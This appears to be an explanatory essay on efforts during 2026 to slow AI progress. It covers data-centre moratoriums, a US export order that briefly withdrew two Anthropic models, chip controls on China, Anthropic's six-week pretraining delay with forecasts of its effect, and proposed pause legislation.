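Some data centre moratoriums cover places where nobody plans to build. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal but adopted a six-month moratorium in August 2026 because developers had approached neighbouring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, did something similar after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Data Center Watch describes this as a new phase in which governments make rules before any developer arrives. These moratoriums don't delay any existing project, though they may deter developers from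 applying.

In other places, the developer already has the permission it needs, or the new rules exempt projects approved earlier. A six-month pause on building permits also doesn't delay a developer who won't need one for a year. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that, for these reasons, only 1.5 of about 20 gigawatts faced delay. The rise to 2.3 gigawatts by October is small compared with 38 gigawatts, though it took only a few weeks.

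Most local moratoriums are meant to be temporary. Officials usually want time to write rules about noise, water and who pays for new power lines. Exceptions include Independence County in Arkansas, which has halted data centres until 2031 because of its limited water supply.

### New York and Texas

A state can block data centres at many sites at once. In mid-July 2026, New York became the first to halt new large data centres statewide. In her executive order, Governor Kathy Hochul said they threatened to raise utility bills and deplete natural resources. The moratorium is supposed to last a year while the state studies their energy demand. New York intends to make data centres pay more for electricity or supply their own.

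These rules set conditions for building, and AI developers can probably afford to meet them. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running continuously would spend about $600 million a year on electricity. If New York's rules raised that by half, the extra $300 million a year would be under 1 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that the building and its chips cost. Developers that don't want to wait can also build in Pennsylvania.

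Texas matters much more to the industry, with almost 30 per cent of the American capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2028. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid, and it began on 3 August. On 21 September the state also froze permits from its environmental regulator. Barkin and colleagues point out that the freeze covers on-site power, so developers can't avoid the audit by burning gas on their own land.

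How much the halt in permits delays AI depends on how long it lasts. The grid operator planned to file its audit on 10 December. If the state resumed issuing permits soon afterwards, developers would lose about three months, a delay some could absorb. If the state waited until the legislative session ended in late May 2027, they would lose about eight months, or nearly a year if it also waited for new laws to take effect. The largest threat to American data-centre construction therefore comes from a state government, although three months earlier most attention was on towns and counties.

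### How much could this slow AI down?

SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2028. Developers hadn't started building most of it by November 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 30 gigawatts was in states where at least one nominee for governor wanted a pause. If the less restrictive nominee won every race, the capacity exposed to a pause would be 5.7 gigawatts.

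If American capacity would otherwise double in 2028 and keep doubling every year, losing 5.7 of the 62.2 gigawatts would put it about 25 days behind, and losing 30 gigawatts would put it about five months behind. Both figures overstate the likely delay, because some projects in those states already have permits and others would be delayed rather than cancelled. A pause in so many states would still be a serious problem for companies that have promised investors rapid growth.

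The effect on training might be smaller than these figures suggest, because companies use data centres both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. A company short of capacity can limit customers' use to protect its training runs, though it would lose revenue and perhaps investors' confidence. Local opposition might therefore slow AI more by making it less profitable than by leaving researchers without chips.

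Residents can't stop a company from using the data centres it already has or from finding methods that need less compute. They also can't block a project that moves abroad. If Americans slowed construction enough, developers could build more in countries where the public is keener on AI, though they would need enough electricity there and permission to export the chips.

If the data centre goes to another country, residents who wanted to keep their water supply and avoid higher electricity bills have succeeded, and they may be content with that. But the move delays superintelligence by a few months at most, which is little gain for anyone who wanted to prevent it.

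## What governments and companies have held back

If anyone can hold AI back, it should be governments and the companies that build it, and both tried during 2026. Residents may spend months at county meetings to stop a single data centre, but on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two most capable models, and Anthropic shut out every customer the same day.

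### How the government withdrew two models

The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was very good at hacking, and officials saw this as a threat to national security.

No federal law clearly let officials approve or ban an AI model, so they used export controls. These rules limit what Americans may send abroad, and can treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

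CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the US order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't tell which customers were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A company that already checked nationality could probably have kept serving Americans, so a similar order might have much less effect next time.

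The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Customers had been without the models for 19 days. The government wanted to keep a hacking tool away from foreigners and did not object to the models' existence, so the controls only briefly delayed their use.

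Anthropic could also carry on with its research. The only part of the order that directly affected the laboratory was the ban on foreign employees, who would have lost the use of the company's best models as research tools. A year-long ban might have done real damage. But Amodei dates the recent acceleration in AI progress to about the same summer, so any slowdown from the order must have been small.

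The government could act this quickly because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers it learns in training. No company can then switch the model off, but Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

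### Permission to release

OpenAI was more careful two weeks later, on 26 June, when it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after telling the government who the partners were. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it. By 8 July the administration had approved a general release.

An executive order of 2 June promised a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models and expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration created a licensing system anyway, because after Anthropic's experience no developer could safely refuse a request. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In a later Lawfare piece, *The Many Open Questions*,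 Conner (2026) writes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether companies may still share models with other governments.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly worries that a president could use the same power to favour one company or punish another. The Defense Department had already been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. People who want advanced AI stopped should share some of this worry, because the officials who hold this power also want America to lead the world in AI.

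Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting American models could help Chinese companies develop and sell rival ones. Delays of two or three weeks were probably too short to redirect much development or business to China, but foreign customers now know that Washington can cut them off without notice.

### Cutting off a rival's chips

America has been trying to slow China down with chip controls for much longer. But a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

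Suppose the rule made a Chinese company take a year over each major release instead of six months, and each release was as big an improvement as before. The company would make six months' progress each year. If it started six months behind an American competitor that kept its usual pace, it would be a year behind after one year and 18 months behind after two. This would seriously delay the company but would not directly affect when the first developer reaches advanced AI.

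The United States is using its control of chips to make sure that an American company develops advanced AI first. This hurts Chinese developers, as well as Nvidia and the data-centre owners who would have served them. The conflict of interest between the two states has led the United States to obstruct China while American companies continue, which shifts AI development worldwide towards American developers.

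Tighter chip controls might still make a slowdown easier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills that would tighten them, and that he argues America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. On this view, a longer lead gives American companies more time to work on safety before anyone overtakes them. But they could also use the lead to go faster, and nothing in the chip rules prevents that. China may also be less willing to negotiate a joint slowdown with a country that is trying to hold it back, although the two governments are still talking. Amodei welcomed a September agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

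### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic kept selling its existing models during the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects.

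Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that it was a sacrifice, and one asked in the comments whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic should also be able to check whether the pause is real.

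The delay served Anthropic's interests as well as the public's, because anyone who stole the weights would get a very expensive model for free. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the company's proposals as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. That may be true, but a delay that is good for business still gives researchers more time.

### Why six weeks might cost only two or three days

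Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They suspect the true figure is slightly higher.

Their model tracks "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more useful to AI researchers, who then make faster progress. The forecasters must judge how much effective compute each milestone will take. Their favourite method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They estimate how long the *extra* speed takes to double and assume that it keeps doubling. For example, if AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed would be 0.5. Three doublings would bring it to 4, making programmers five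 times as fast. They extend the trend until a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI.

The estimated effect of Anthropic's delay is small because the forecasters assume that research continues during it. Staff can still run experiments with existing models, and by January they will have better methods to use in pretraining. A much simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If the next model would make research 5 per cent faster than the current one, working without it for 42 days would delay progress by about two days.

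Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, while Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones:

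| Wait before each new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for the first two milestones) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

A short wait slows progress more than a longer delay to one training run because it recurs with every new model. But Gould and Bostock point out that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. A delay of 126 days is about four months, less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain.

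Lifland stresses that these figures are highly uncertain. Both sets come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. The estimates also assume that the wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. If only Anthropic waited, OpenAI and Google could pass it. The model estimates when capabilities arrive, not how safe they are. If the employees Anthropic moved to alignment found a serious flaw during those six weeks, the delay would have been far more valuable than the two-day figure suggests.

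Even a few months' delay could matter if advanced AI is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected AI to outdo a company's entire human research staff in 2027. They cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, with AI causing perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it isn't evidence that a slowdown is impossible.

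### Promises to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It then delayed a training run in November without having promised to, which shows that a company can hold back when it wants to. But outsiders can't rely on such a delay, because the company is free to end it or never repeat it.

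In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier. He argues that a leading company can move the rest of the industry towards safer practices because its competitors want to hire the same people. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify racing. He adds that a company in second place could have much of the same influence, which Amodei partly concedes in a footnote.

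Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, explained why Anthropic might ask everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI first, and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. They would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But the leaders of every company can believe they are the careful ones, and if they all do, each has what looks like a responsible reason to continue and none will stop.

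In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. These employees would be hard to replace, so a threat to resign could have given them more leverage than the protesters outside their offices have, but the statement only made a request.

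### From voluntary steps to law

The government's main response so far has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to Amodei, it calls for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. Evaluators don't delay anything by themselves, but they could later help check whether companies were complying with a slowdown.

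Amodei wants legislation that would let the government use a defined procedure to block the training, internal use, and release of dangerous models. Lifland expects bitter arguments over what counts as dangerous but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own work. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on AI models, as long as companies can challenge them in court.

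A bill introduced in California on 8 December would go further in restricting AI companies' own research. Forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could spend on research into more capable AI, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. The forecasters advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. The approach they describe is almost the opposite of the one officials took in June, when Anthropic's customers lost Fable but its research continued. Under the California bill, customers could use a new model at once, but the company's own researchers would have to wait.
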